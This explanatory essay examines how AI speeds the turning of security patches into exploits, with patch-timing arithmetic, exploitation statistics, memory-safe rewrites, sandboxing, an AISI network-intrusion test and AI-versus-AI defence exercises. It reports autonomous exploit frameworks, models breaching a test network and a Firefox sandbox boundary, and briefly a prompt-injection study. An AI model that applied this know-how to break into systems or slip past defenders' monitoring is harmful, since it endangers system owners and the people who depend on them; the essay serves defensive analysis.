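curl's maintainers can publish a fix, but they can't install it on other people's machines. Once the fix is visible, attackers can study it while owners are still deciding when to update. The outcome depends on how long attackers need to write an exploit and how long owners take to install the patch.

### What attackers can learn from a fix

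An attacker looking for a zero-day in a large program may have to search millions of lines of code without knowing whether there is anything to find. A patch often changes only a few dozen lines. Those lines show where the flaw was and often what was wrong, because developers tend to fix a flaw by adding the missing check. In the invented image library, the patch would compare the size a file declares with its true size. Anyone who read that change would know that older versions don't check the declared size.

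Maintainers can't easily hide a flaw once they publish the fix. Attackers can read the fix in open-source code, and they can compare the old and new versions of a closed program as soon as its maker releases the update. The flaw is also described in the public notice issued to get owners to install the patch.

Exploiting a patched flaw used to take a lot of skilled work. Someone had to find the security fix in a release that could also contain hundreds of unrelated changes, understand it and write a working exploit. A model can read every change as soon as it appears and test its own attempts, much as Mozilla's harness does.

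Murphy and Stone expected AI to help attackers look for similar flaws that a patch doesn't fix, as researchers already do with curl's patches, and to speed up the search for machines still running the old version.

### A framework that turns patches into exploits

In November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Blum and Vanderlee) reported the first case Google knew of in which attackers used an AI framework to turn patches into exploits with no person involved. Riley (2026) summarizes the finding in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. The framework, exploit_agent, was on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. It used several language models, some running on private hardware, to monitor patches for popular web applications. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

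The same server held data stolen from victims, and Google's evidence suggests that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Only two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

The discovery shows that someone built such a system, but not how well it worked. The server also held ordinary attack scripts, so the stolen data doesn't by itself show how many victims the framework reached. Riley notes that frameworks running without restraint leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

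In a case from late August, attackers exploited two flaws in print-management servers made by PaperCut before the flaws became public. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits of their own. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organizations. Its operators probably also used language models to build their exploits. In one break-in, they gained administrator rights over the victim's network within minutes.

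### When a rumor was enough

Attackers may not need to see the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy maintains cohttp, a library that programs written in OCaml use to communicate over the web. In August 2026, he received a private report of a flaw that a model had found. According to *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026), he gave his own AI agent the code and a rough idea of where to look, but no description of the flaw or line number. In under a minute, the agent found several related problems and built a working exploit against a test server.

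Madhavapeddy then posted his proposed fix publicly for review. About ten minutes later, his web server's logs showed strangers trying the same kind of attack. Madhavapeddy (2026) concludes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that someone who knew roughly what the flaw was could have exploited it well before the patch was available.

The agent's result is better evidence than the probes, though it comes from one library and one maintainer. Automated scanners constantly try common attacks on web servers, and this was a common type of flaw, so the timing of the probes could be a coincidence.

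The case is a problem for embargoes, in which people who know about a flaw keep quiet until a fix is ready. An embargo works only if outsiders can't find the flaw from whatever leaks out, and a vague remark in a chat channel may now be enough. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's view that the speed of discovery calls for new processes. Madhavapeddy wants open-source projects to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Anyone could read his own fix for eight days before users could install it as a normal update. Cornelißen dates the public proposal to August 14, and Madhavapeddy announced the release on August 22.

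### How much an earlier exploit matters

Suppose owners patch half of the remaining machines every *h* days. The share still unpatched *t* days after the release is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

If *h* is 30, an attacker whose exploit is ready on day 30 finds 50% of the machines unpatched. If AI lets the attacker finish on day 1, the share is 98%. To reduce it to 50%, owners would have to patch half the machines in one day.

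| Exploit ready | Unpatched if owners patch half every 30 days | Half every 7 days | Half every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| Day 4 | 91% | 67% | 6% |
| Day 7 | 85% | 50% | 1% |
| Day 30 | 50% | 5% | Almost none |

Owners therefore have to work thirty times as fast to cancel the attacker's gain. But this assumes that attackers reach every vulnerable machine as soon as the exploit works, as a program that spreads by itself nearly can. Many attackers work through their targets over weeks, and then the total time that machines spend exposed matters more. Adding up the unpatched share from day *T*, when the exploit is ready, gives an average exposure window of

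2^(−*T*/*h*) × *h* / ln 2

days per machine, counting machines patched in time as zero. With a half-life of 30 days, the average is about 22 days if the exploit is ready on day 30 and 42 days if it is ready on day 1. To get back to 22 days, owners would need a half-life of about 16 days, so they would have to work only about twice as fast.

Both calculations count time from when owners can install the patch. If attackers learn of the flaw earlier, from a rumor or a fix that hasn't been released yet, every machine is also exposed during the wait for the patch, and faster installation can't prevent that.

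### Google's count of exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group tested for these effects in its September 2026 trends study, which covers January 2025 to August 2026. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the study's main figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11.

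Google's chart splits exploited flaws into zero-days and n-days. Subtracting the zero-days from the total leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, but these numbers are small enough for rounding to matter. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025, and its separate review of that year's zero-days counted 90, which leaves about 3 n-days a month. The 2026 total of 141 exploited flaws in eight months leaves between 6 and 7 n-days a month. Exploitation of n-days therefore at least doubled and may have nearly tripled.

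Google suggests that n-days account for most of the growth, possibly because attackers use AI to analyze patches. The counts narrowly support the claim about n-days, but they can't establish the cause. There were 22 zero-days in August but an average of only about 9 a month in the other seven months, barely more than in 2025, so a few more months like August would change the conclusion.

The n-day count also excludes some exploitation that happens after disclosure. The PaperCut flaws count as zero-days under Google Threat Intelligence Group's definition, even though the campaign against hundreds of organizations came after disclosure.

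Attackers have also moved toward more serious flaws. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that in 2025 they exploited 28 flaws that Google rates high-risk, and in the first eight months of 2026 they exploited 75. The high-risk share of exploited flaws rose from 22% to 53%. Among disclosed flaws, the high-risk share rose only from 2.6% in January to 3.3% in August. The number of high-risk disclosures grew from 131 to 350 between those months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, but total disclosures also doubled.

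Flaws that AI probably discovered tend to be more serious than others. Half of them let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rates 58% of them medium-risk and 39% low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so the difference is a shift from low to medium risk. Google attributes much of this shift to researchers pointing their agents at important systems.

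A defender's discovery can help attackers. An AI agent made by Hacktron found one of these flaws, a serious one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. If owners patched half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, 91% of all affected machines would still have been unpatched after four days. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

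### Why other counts look calmer

Even in Google's data, attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Two security companies also found that exploitation was growing more slowly than disclosures. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* describes early exploitation as steady, with roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. Rapid7 counted 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, while newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40.

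These totals come from different lists, so they are hard to compare with Google's. Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks exploitation, counted 674 flaws added to public catalogs of exploited flaws in the same eight months for which Google counted 141. It dates each flaw by its first catalog listing, which may come long after the first attack. Each company's count can still be compared with its own earlier counts, and two of the three were flat.

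Attackers who exploit flaws sooner after disclosure can reach more unpatched machines, even if they don't exploit more flaws. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that half of exploited flaws had their first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier. If the number of unpatched machines halved every 30 days, about 16% would still be unpatched after 80 days, compared with 6% after 120.

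Rapid7's figures suggest a much shorter delay. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The most likely reason for the difference is that Rapid7 counts a few dozen serious flaws per quarter, while VulnCheck's much longer list includes many flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites. Owners of widely used business software should probably plan for the shorter delay.

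### What a mean of minus seven days measures

The most widely quoted number in this debate is a mean time-to-exploit of minus 7 days, from Mandiant's report *M-Trends 2026*. Mandiant is the part of Google that investigates break-ins. In *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), it explains that the number means attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists.

The figure is a mean, so a few very early attacks can make it negative. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws 10 days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean is

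(9 × 10 − 160) / 10 = −7 days

although owners had 10 days to install nine of the ten patches. IT Brief New Zealand takes a negative mean as a sign that most of the flaws were zero-days, but in this example only one in ten was. A median, or separate figures for zero-days and n-days, would tell owners more.

The mean also doesn't measure how fast attackers turn patches into exploits, because it includes attacks that began before the patch existed. It would fall if attackers used more zero-days, even if they turned patches into exploits at the same speed as before. It would also fall if investigators got better at spotting old break-ins and dated the first exploitation earlier. The mean covers only flaws that attackers exploited.

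Comparisons between years also need care. Zero Day Clock's mean was minus 8 hours in July 2026, compared with 21.5 days in 2025 and almost two months in 2024, and more than 80% of the exploits it tracked involved zero-days. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, recent means will be too low because they leave out late exploits that haven't happened yet. Attackers have had two more years to exploit flaws from 2024 than flaws from 2026.

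Still, Mandiant's figure is a useful warning that installing patches promptly cannot prevent every attack. It also can't remove an attacker who is already inside. After Citrix fixed two zero-days in its NetScaler network devices in September, Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the fixes.

### Organizations that patch slowly

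Many of the worst attacks have exploited flaws that already had a patch. Murphy and Stone describe the 2017 WannaCry attack, which spread between computers through a flaw in Windows, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier, but the attack still reached hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, though victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

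The developers of Apache Struts, which the American credit agency Equifax used to build web applications, announced a serious flaw on March 6, 2017. Equifax finished patching within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it on May 13, stayed until July 30 and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax relied on employees to know which software ran where. An earlier audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching tools, but the company had introduced neither in time.

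Murphy and Stone argue that trailing-edge organizations now need to do more than catch up with today's best practice. A company that installs every patch within two weeks is safe from attackers who need three weeks to write an exploit, but it can be exposed for 13 days if they need only one day. Most British businesses don't aim to install every patch within two weeks.

However, earlier exploits add much less to the danger for the slowest organizations. If an organization's machines have a patching half-life of 180 days, 89% are still unpatched when an exploit is ready on day 30, compared with more than 99% when it is ready on day 1. For machines with a half-life of one day, the same change raises the unpatched share from almost zero to 50%. Faster exploit writing therefore hurts prompt organizations most, because they used to finish patching before the exploit was ready. The slowest organizations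 have more to fear from Murphy and Stone's other prediction, that cheaper attacks will reach companies that criminals used to ignore.

One reply is that slow patchers are becoming less important, because phones and browsers increasingly update themselves and many companies rent software run by a provider, which can patch it for every customer at once. Google's study gives this some support. According to the study, cloud providers often fix AI-discovered flaws without requesting a CVE number, so public catalogs probably overstate the share of flaws that customers have to patch themselves.

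But providers can't patch software that customers wrote themselves, as many have. Another gap is equipment at the edge of a company's network, such as firewalls, which accounted for 14% of the flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026. Google rated more than 65% of those flaws high or critical risk. A flaw that the provider of a hosted service misses also exposes all of its customers at once.

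Automatic updates can't help a device whose maker no longer writes patches. Its half-life is effectively infinite, and it stays exposed until the owner disconnects or replaces it. Zero Day Clock's data from decoy machines show that attackers were still trying to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018 in the first week of September 2026. These attempts take so little effort that they are worth making even if they rarely succeed, so we can't infer from them how many old machines remain.

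### The risk of installing too quickly

Owners also have good reason to wait, since a patch can stop a program from working. Suppose one patch in 200 halts a factory at a cost of $100,000. Installing each patch immediately then has an expected cost of $500. If the factory waits a week, other customers will probably discover the problem first. If a break-in would cost $1 million, waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of a break-in during that week is below 1 in 2,000. Waiting was reasonable when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit, but it may not be if they need a day.

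AI-written patches could make the choice harder. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex, high-impact flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they report that few patches closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix the flaw. They recommend supervision by engineers who know the code, which takes time. The success rate for ordinary flaws today is probably higher, because the researchers chose difficult flaws and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

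If hurried patches failed once in 50 times instead of once in 200, the expected cost of installing immediately would rise to $2,000. The factory would then do better to wait unless the chance of a break-in that week exceeded 1 in 500. Careful owners may therefore wait longer to install patches that are released faster but are less reliable. A factory with many machines can reduce both risks by testing the patch on a few for a day before installing it on the rest, but an attacker with a one-day exploit could break into the unpatched machines during that day.

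## Defenses that do not depend on finding every flaw

Scanning and patching deal with flaws one at a time, so an attacker can get in through a single flaw everyone missed or a single machine nobody updated. Other defenses work even against flaws nobody has found. Developers can make a whole class of mistakes impossible or limit what an attacker gains from any one mistake, and security teams can watch for intruders and expel them. AI reduces the work needed for all three defenses, but by different amounts.

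### Removing a whole class of flaw

The flaw in the invented image library was a memory error, which is easy to make in languages such as C and C++. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use memory after freeing it. The finished program also checks that each write fits within the memory set aside for it. A false size in an image file might still crash the library, but it would not let an attacker overwrite other memory. Programmers can bypass some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe", which reviewers have to examine closely.

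Older figures collected by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, suggest how much memory-safe languages could help. Memory errors made up about 70% of the flaws to which Microsoft assigned CVE numbers each year and about 70% of the serious flaws in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. Of 58 zero-days that attackers used in one year, 39 involved memory corruption. If developers add 100 flaws a month and 70 are memory errors, switching completely to memory-safe languages would reduce the number of new flaws to 30 a month. Those would include logic flaws, such as showing a file to the wrong person.

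Developers can also remove a class of flaw without changing languages. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, describes an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query was open to SQL injection, where a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database may run part of that text as a command. The team wrote one function that kept commands and user text apart, moved every query to it, and added an automatic check that rejected queries sent any other way. This fixed thousands of flaws within a week or two, and they did not come back.

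Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, recommends this approach even to teams with more reports than they can handle, although it will delay individual fixes. By Gaynor's count, it suits six of the ten most common causes of known exploited flaws in 2025, including the top three.

Catanzaro puts more faith in scanning. In talks in 2024 and 2025, he argued that even experienced GNOME developers would inevitably fail to write secure code in unsafe languages. He now thinks AI can find enough of their mistakes to change this. Scanning is quicker to start than a rewrite, but developers have to repeat it whenever the code changes or a better model appears. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group expects scanning to leave far fewer flaws in C and C++ programs, but still expects developers to move to Rust. One of his reasons is that models write better code in languages with stricter rules.

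The main obstacle has been the cost of rewriting. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. One person can't carefully read nearly 49,000 lines a day, so confidence in the result has to come mostly from tests. Aas likewise expects programs with thorough tests to benefit most from AI-assisted rewriting.

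*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who drove most of the work put the AI bill, which excludes wages, at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Both cases show that rewriting has become much cheaper, but not how much safer the programs became. To find out, researchers would have to search the old and new versions equally hard for flaws and compare the results. A rewrite can introduce new mistakes and copy the old program's logic errors.

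A machine-checked proof can rule out flaws of logic too. Developers state precisely how the code must behave, for example that it never writes outside the memory it has set aside, and then write a mathematical proof that it always behaves that way. A small program checks each step of the proof. The proof covers only the stated requirements, so the code could still violate one that the developers forgot to include. The proof also assumes that the processor works correctly.

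Such proofs have required many hours from scarce experts. AI should reduce the work of writing the proof more than the work of writing the statement to be proved. A model can keep trying until it finds a valid proof because the checker immediately catches any wrong step, but no checker can verify that the statement is the right one to prove.

### Limiting what one flaw gives an attacker

No programming language or proof prevents every flaw, so designers also plan for parts of a program to fail. A sandbox runs risky code with few permissions. Firefox handles each website in a sandboxed process, so an attacker who takes over that process usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Mozilla therefore says that a single flaw, even one it rates high severity, is usually not enough to compromise the browser.

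Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of getting through each layer of defense, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *k* layers is *p*^*k*. If *p* is 10%, three layers let through one attack in 1,000. If better models raise *p* to 50%, the same three layers let through one in eight, 125 times as many. A single layer would let through only five times as many as before, but that would be half of all attacks. Adding layers therefore still helps, although designers would need ten layers at 50% to get back to about one in 1,000.

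Mozilla's search of Firefox tested some of these barriers. Mozilla let the model look for ways out of the sandbox as if it already controlled the process inside. Researchers had previously escaped by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser so that code could no longer alter them, rather than fixing each escape separately. According to the logs, the model tried this attack many times and the frozen prototypes stopped it. This is stronger evidence that the defense works than a lack of bug reports, because a capable model is known to have tried to get past it.

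The model did get past RLBox, which isolates outside libraries within a Firefox process. It found a gap in the code that checks values as they pass from the isolated side to the trusted side. Barriers are also software and can have flaws. But Mozilla can examine the code at one boundary much more thoroughly than it can examine every library behind it, and a single repair there protects against flaws in all of them.

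Sandboxes use extra memory and processing time, and developers have to divide a program into parts and decide what each part may do. AI can help rewrite the program into separate parts, but running them in sandboxes still takes extra memory and time. Permissions that are too tight also stop people from doing their work, so someone has to decide how much inconvenience is acceptable.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

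Company networks also have layers, such as accounts with limited permissions and machines that can reach only certain others. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of how such a network fares against current models. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The designers of AISI's earlier networks had planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route.

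| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier network with a planted route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of such a run. But each attempt cost $168, so even a 78% success rate would be alarming.

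Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no login details, they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold would. The test therefore provides little evidence about the network's outer defenses, though both Astra models got past the inner ones in every completed run. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

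The most important limitation is that no security team was watching. Automated controls were running, but nobody investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. A typical run by the faster model lasted more than 15 hours, so a team that noticed the attack would have had time to react. AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from those that start with an existing foothold, which will address the setup error but not the lack of defenders.

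### Catching an intruder in time

When both sides search for flaws, an attacker needs only one that the defenders missed. Inside a monitored network the position is reversed, because one alarm can give the intruder away. If each of *n* steps has a chance *q* of raising an alarm that defenders act on, their chance of catching the intruder is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

AISI's easier network took 32 steps to complete. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting an intruder at each step, they would catch 81% of intruders who took that many. If intruders became quieter and the chance fell to 1%, defenders would catch only 28%. The formula assumes that detection at each step is independent of the other steps, but an intruder who has found one quiet method may be able to use it repeatedly.

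Models are improving at evasion, although there is little public measurement of it. Irregular's set of 22 short tasks covered evasion, network attacks and the exploitation of flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, but that total does not measure evasion by itself.

Alerts help only if defenders act on them. In August 2026, CISA described two exercises in which its testers attacked real organizations with the organizations' consent. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that one organization's tools raised alerts after the testers had compromised four workstations, but its defenders struggled to act on the alerts. Defenders at the other, a water organization, quickly contained the first break-in, but when testing resumed, the testers found weaknesses in the systems that managed the organization's accounts.

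AI can read every alert at any hour, which makes monitoring much cheaper, but responding is harder to automate. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. An attacker's program can easily check whether an exploit worked, but defenders often have no clear sign of success. A failed attack may also do the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive action can shut down the business it was meant to protect. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon therefore wants people to weigh such actions and be accountable for them. He suggests judging each one by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

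His argument applies less to actions that are easy to undo. Disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes inconveniences one person, so an AI system can reasonably do it on weak evidence, whereas disconnecting a hospital's records system needs much stronger evidence. A company that has already divided its network into isolated parts can leave more decisions to AI, because each mistake affects less of the network.

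Most attacks also do not require the abilities seen in Zero Energy. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary precautions should still stop many of these attacks, though defenders have less time to notice when a precaution has failed.

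### AI attackers against AI defenders

Several groups have run exercises with AI on both sides. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams of agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to defend one machine and attack the opponent's identical one. Each team's defending agent had full control of its machine, while its attacking agent knew only the target's address.

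Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54% of the 46 team performances, and attackers broke in during 28%. But defenders patched a flaw and kept every service fully available in only 24%, and in 15% they also kept the attackers out. Neither of these stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28%, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

The other 85% includes cases in which the defender patched nothing but the attacker never got in, so it is not the attackers' win rate. The most common result was a draw in which neither team achieved a serious break-in. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also found mostly ties in 20-minute matches between different models, though those models are much weaker than the ones in the Zero Energy test.

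*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used larger networks and compared each attack with and without an AI defender. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag (a planted file that proves a break-in) without a defender and none against the paper's best defensive arrangement. In a military scenario, the number of compromised machines fell from 16 to zero. In a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

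A smaller model defended some of these networks equally well, even though it captured no flags there as an attacker. On the company network, it detected the intruder ten times faster than the larger model. But it did not replace stolen passwords, and it locked itself out, so the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Alias Robotics, which employs most of the researchers, also makes the software that ran the agents, so an independent replication would be valuable.

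The exercises define success differently:

| Exercise | What counts as success for the attacker | What counts as success for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Balassone and colleagues | Getting in; up to 300 points for flags | Up to 200 points for keeping services running; patches counted separately |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Flags captured or machines taken over | Fewer losses than with no defender |
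| *BlueSTAR* (2026) | Gaining access, with more weight the earlier it happens | Less access over time than with no defender |
| *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) | Damage to the network | Low total cost from attacks and defensive actions |

A defender who shut down every service could get a perfect score if the only measure were the number of machines taken. The last exercise in the table avoids this by giving defensive actions a cost. Its score is

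*R* = (1 − *α*) × *R*ₐ + *α* × *R*_d

where *R*ₐ is the score for attack costs, *R*_d the score for defense costs and *α* the weight on defense costs. Higher scores are better. Suppose a cautious defender scores −30 for attacks and −5 for disruption, while an aggressive one scores −10 and −40. With equal weights the cautious defender wins by −17.5 to −25. If disruption gets only a tenth of the weight, the aggressive one wins by −13 to −27.5. A hospital and a weapons laboratory could reasonably choose different winners from the same results.

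*BlueSTAR* also accounts for timing. Its score starts at 1, falls as the attacker gains access, and is added up over the whole game. If an attack lowers the score from 1 to 0.4 after 10 minutes of an hour-long game, the average is 0.5. If the defender delays the same loss until minute 50, the average is 0.9, although both games end in the same state. This measure is sensible when delay gives people time to step in, but it overstates the defender's success when the attacker needs only a minute to copy a secret file.

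### Which contests should end and which should cycle

Removing a class of flaw should end the contest over that class, much as some of the early contests between bacteria and phages ended when the bacteria lost a receptor. Attackers can try many versions of SQL injection, but none will work if the program never mixes user text with commands. Attackers will then move to other classes of flaw.

Sandboxes and permissions should slow the arms race. Designers usually keep old barriers when they add new ones, so earlier attacks keep failing. Attackers can still look for gaps in each barrier, as the model did in RLBox.

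Detection rules should come and go in cycles, because defenders drop rules that raise too many false alarms, and attackers can then return to old methods. *CoDeL* (2026) tested part of this prediction on the related problem of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that an AI agent reads. When only the attacks evolved, their success rate rose from 27% to 66%. When the defense evolved too, the rate fell from 29% to 3% over ten rounds.

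The first result supports the prediction, since a fixed defense became less effective. The second looks more like an arms race that the defender was winning. A trained model may retain old lessons with little effort, whereas a human team has to keep investigating the alarms that each old rule raises. If AI makes old rules easier to keep, detection could cycle less than in the past, though ten rounds are too few to settle this.

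### The fall of 1024-bit RSA

RSA encryption is a test case for the claim that some defenses end the contest between attackers and defenders. An RSA public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can recover the primes can forge the owner's signature or read messages encrypted with the key. The protection depends only on how hard the number is to factor, not on finding flaws in a program. Keys of 1,024 bits (about 309 digits) were once standard.

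The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) describes how it was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent, then Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Weis said many organizations with large collections of these processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

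The work needed to factor a number *N* by the best method in common use, the number field sieve, grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one, but the longer key takes its owner only several times as long to use. Defenders can therefore add far more work than attackers can offset by buying more processors.

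A better method could still erase that lead. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes two such findings by AI agents working with human experts. One is a way around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk.

RSA thus resembles an arms race more than a settled contest. A 1,024-bit key made an attack too expensive but not impossible, so it gave protection only while the attack stayed too expensive. Owners of RSA keys have to keep replacing them with longer ones or with another system, and some old devices will never get the replacement. Rust's memory checks are different, because a larger budget does not help an attacker write past a limit that the program enforces.

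Even if owners switch in time, an attacker who recorded their messages years ago could still read any that relied on a 1,024-bit key for secrecy by factoring that key now.

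## Combining the parts into a forecast, and how published forecasts have fared

How much AI helps each side depends on how fast developers add and remove flaws, how fast attackers find them, and how fast owners install fixes. A small model can show how these speeds combine. Its inputs are illustrative, not estimates for a real product.

### The stock of flaws over a year

Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, its developers add 10 a month, and its maker finds and fixes 20% of the remaining flaws a month. Early on the maker removes about 200 a month, but the removals shrink along with the stock. When 50 flaws are left, 20% is only 10, which equals the number of new ones, so the stock stops falling. After *t* months the number left is

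50 + 950 × *e*^(−0.2*t*)

or about 136 after a year. This treats fixing as continuous. If the maker instead removed a fifth of the stock in one batch each month, 115 would be left.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses an equation of the same form but also counts flaws that disappear when developers retire or rewrite old code. In both versions, the stock of flaws never reaches zero while developers keep adding new ones.

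If AI doubles both the inflow and the removal rate, the floor is still 50, because removing 40% of 50 each month offsets the new inflow of 20. The stock falls to 136 in six months instead of twelve, and to 58 after a year. At the floor, the maker releases 20 fixes a month instead of 10, so the people who run the software have twice as many to install.

### Three machines that run the same code

The next step is to add attackers and owners. The three cases are a browser that updates itself, a hospital network that installs patches slowly, and a device that never gets an update. The cases differ only in what happens after the maker releases a fix.

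| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Starting stock | 1,000 flaws, none known to attackers |
| New flaws | 10 a month |
| Found and fixed by the maker | 20% of the remaining flaws a month |
| Found by attackers on their own | 2% of the flaws they don't yet know a month |
| Time from a fix to an exploit | 3 days |
| Installation half-life | Browser 2 days, hospital 240 days, device never |

Published figures for health care suggest that 240 days is plausible. Cobalt, which sells test attacks to companies, reports that health care organizations took about eight months to resolve half of the serious problems its testers found. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy a fix, which would mean a half-life of about 326 days if hospitals installed fixes at a constant rate. One reason for the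 delay, according to the *UPGRADE* program page from ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, is that hospitals can't easily take devices out of service to test and patch them.

The result to compare is the number of usable flaws on an average machine after a year, meaning unpatched flaws for which attackers have an exploit. The model assumes attackers can exploit every flaw they find or see in a patch, but they actually exploit only a tiny share of disclosed flaws. The totals are therefore far too high, and only the comparisons are meaningful.

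The browser has about 24 usable flaws. Attackers found 23 of them before the maker did, and the other has a fix that hasn't reached the machine. The hospital has the same 23, plus more than 500 with fixes that haven't reached its machines.

The device starts with the same 1,000 flaws and gets neither fixes nor new code. Attackers learn about its flaws from their own searches and from the fixes the maker publishes for newer versions. The number they can use after twelve months is

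1,000 × (1 − *e*^(−0.02 × 12) × *e*^(−0.2 × 11.9)) = 927

where 11.9 is twelve months minus the three days it takes to write an exploit. Without any published fixes to study, they would know only 213.

The next table changes one input at a time, always by a factor of two and in the direction that should help defenders.

| Change (all illustrative) | Browser | Hospital | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
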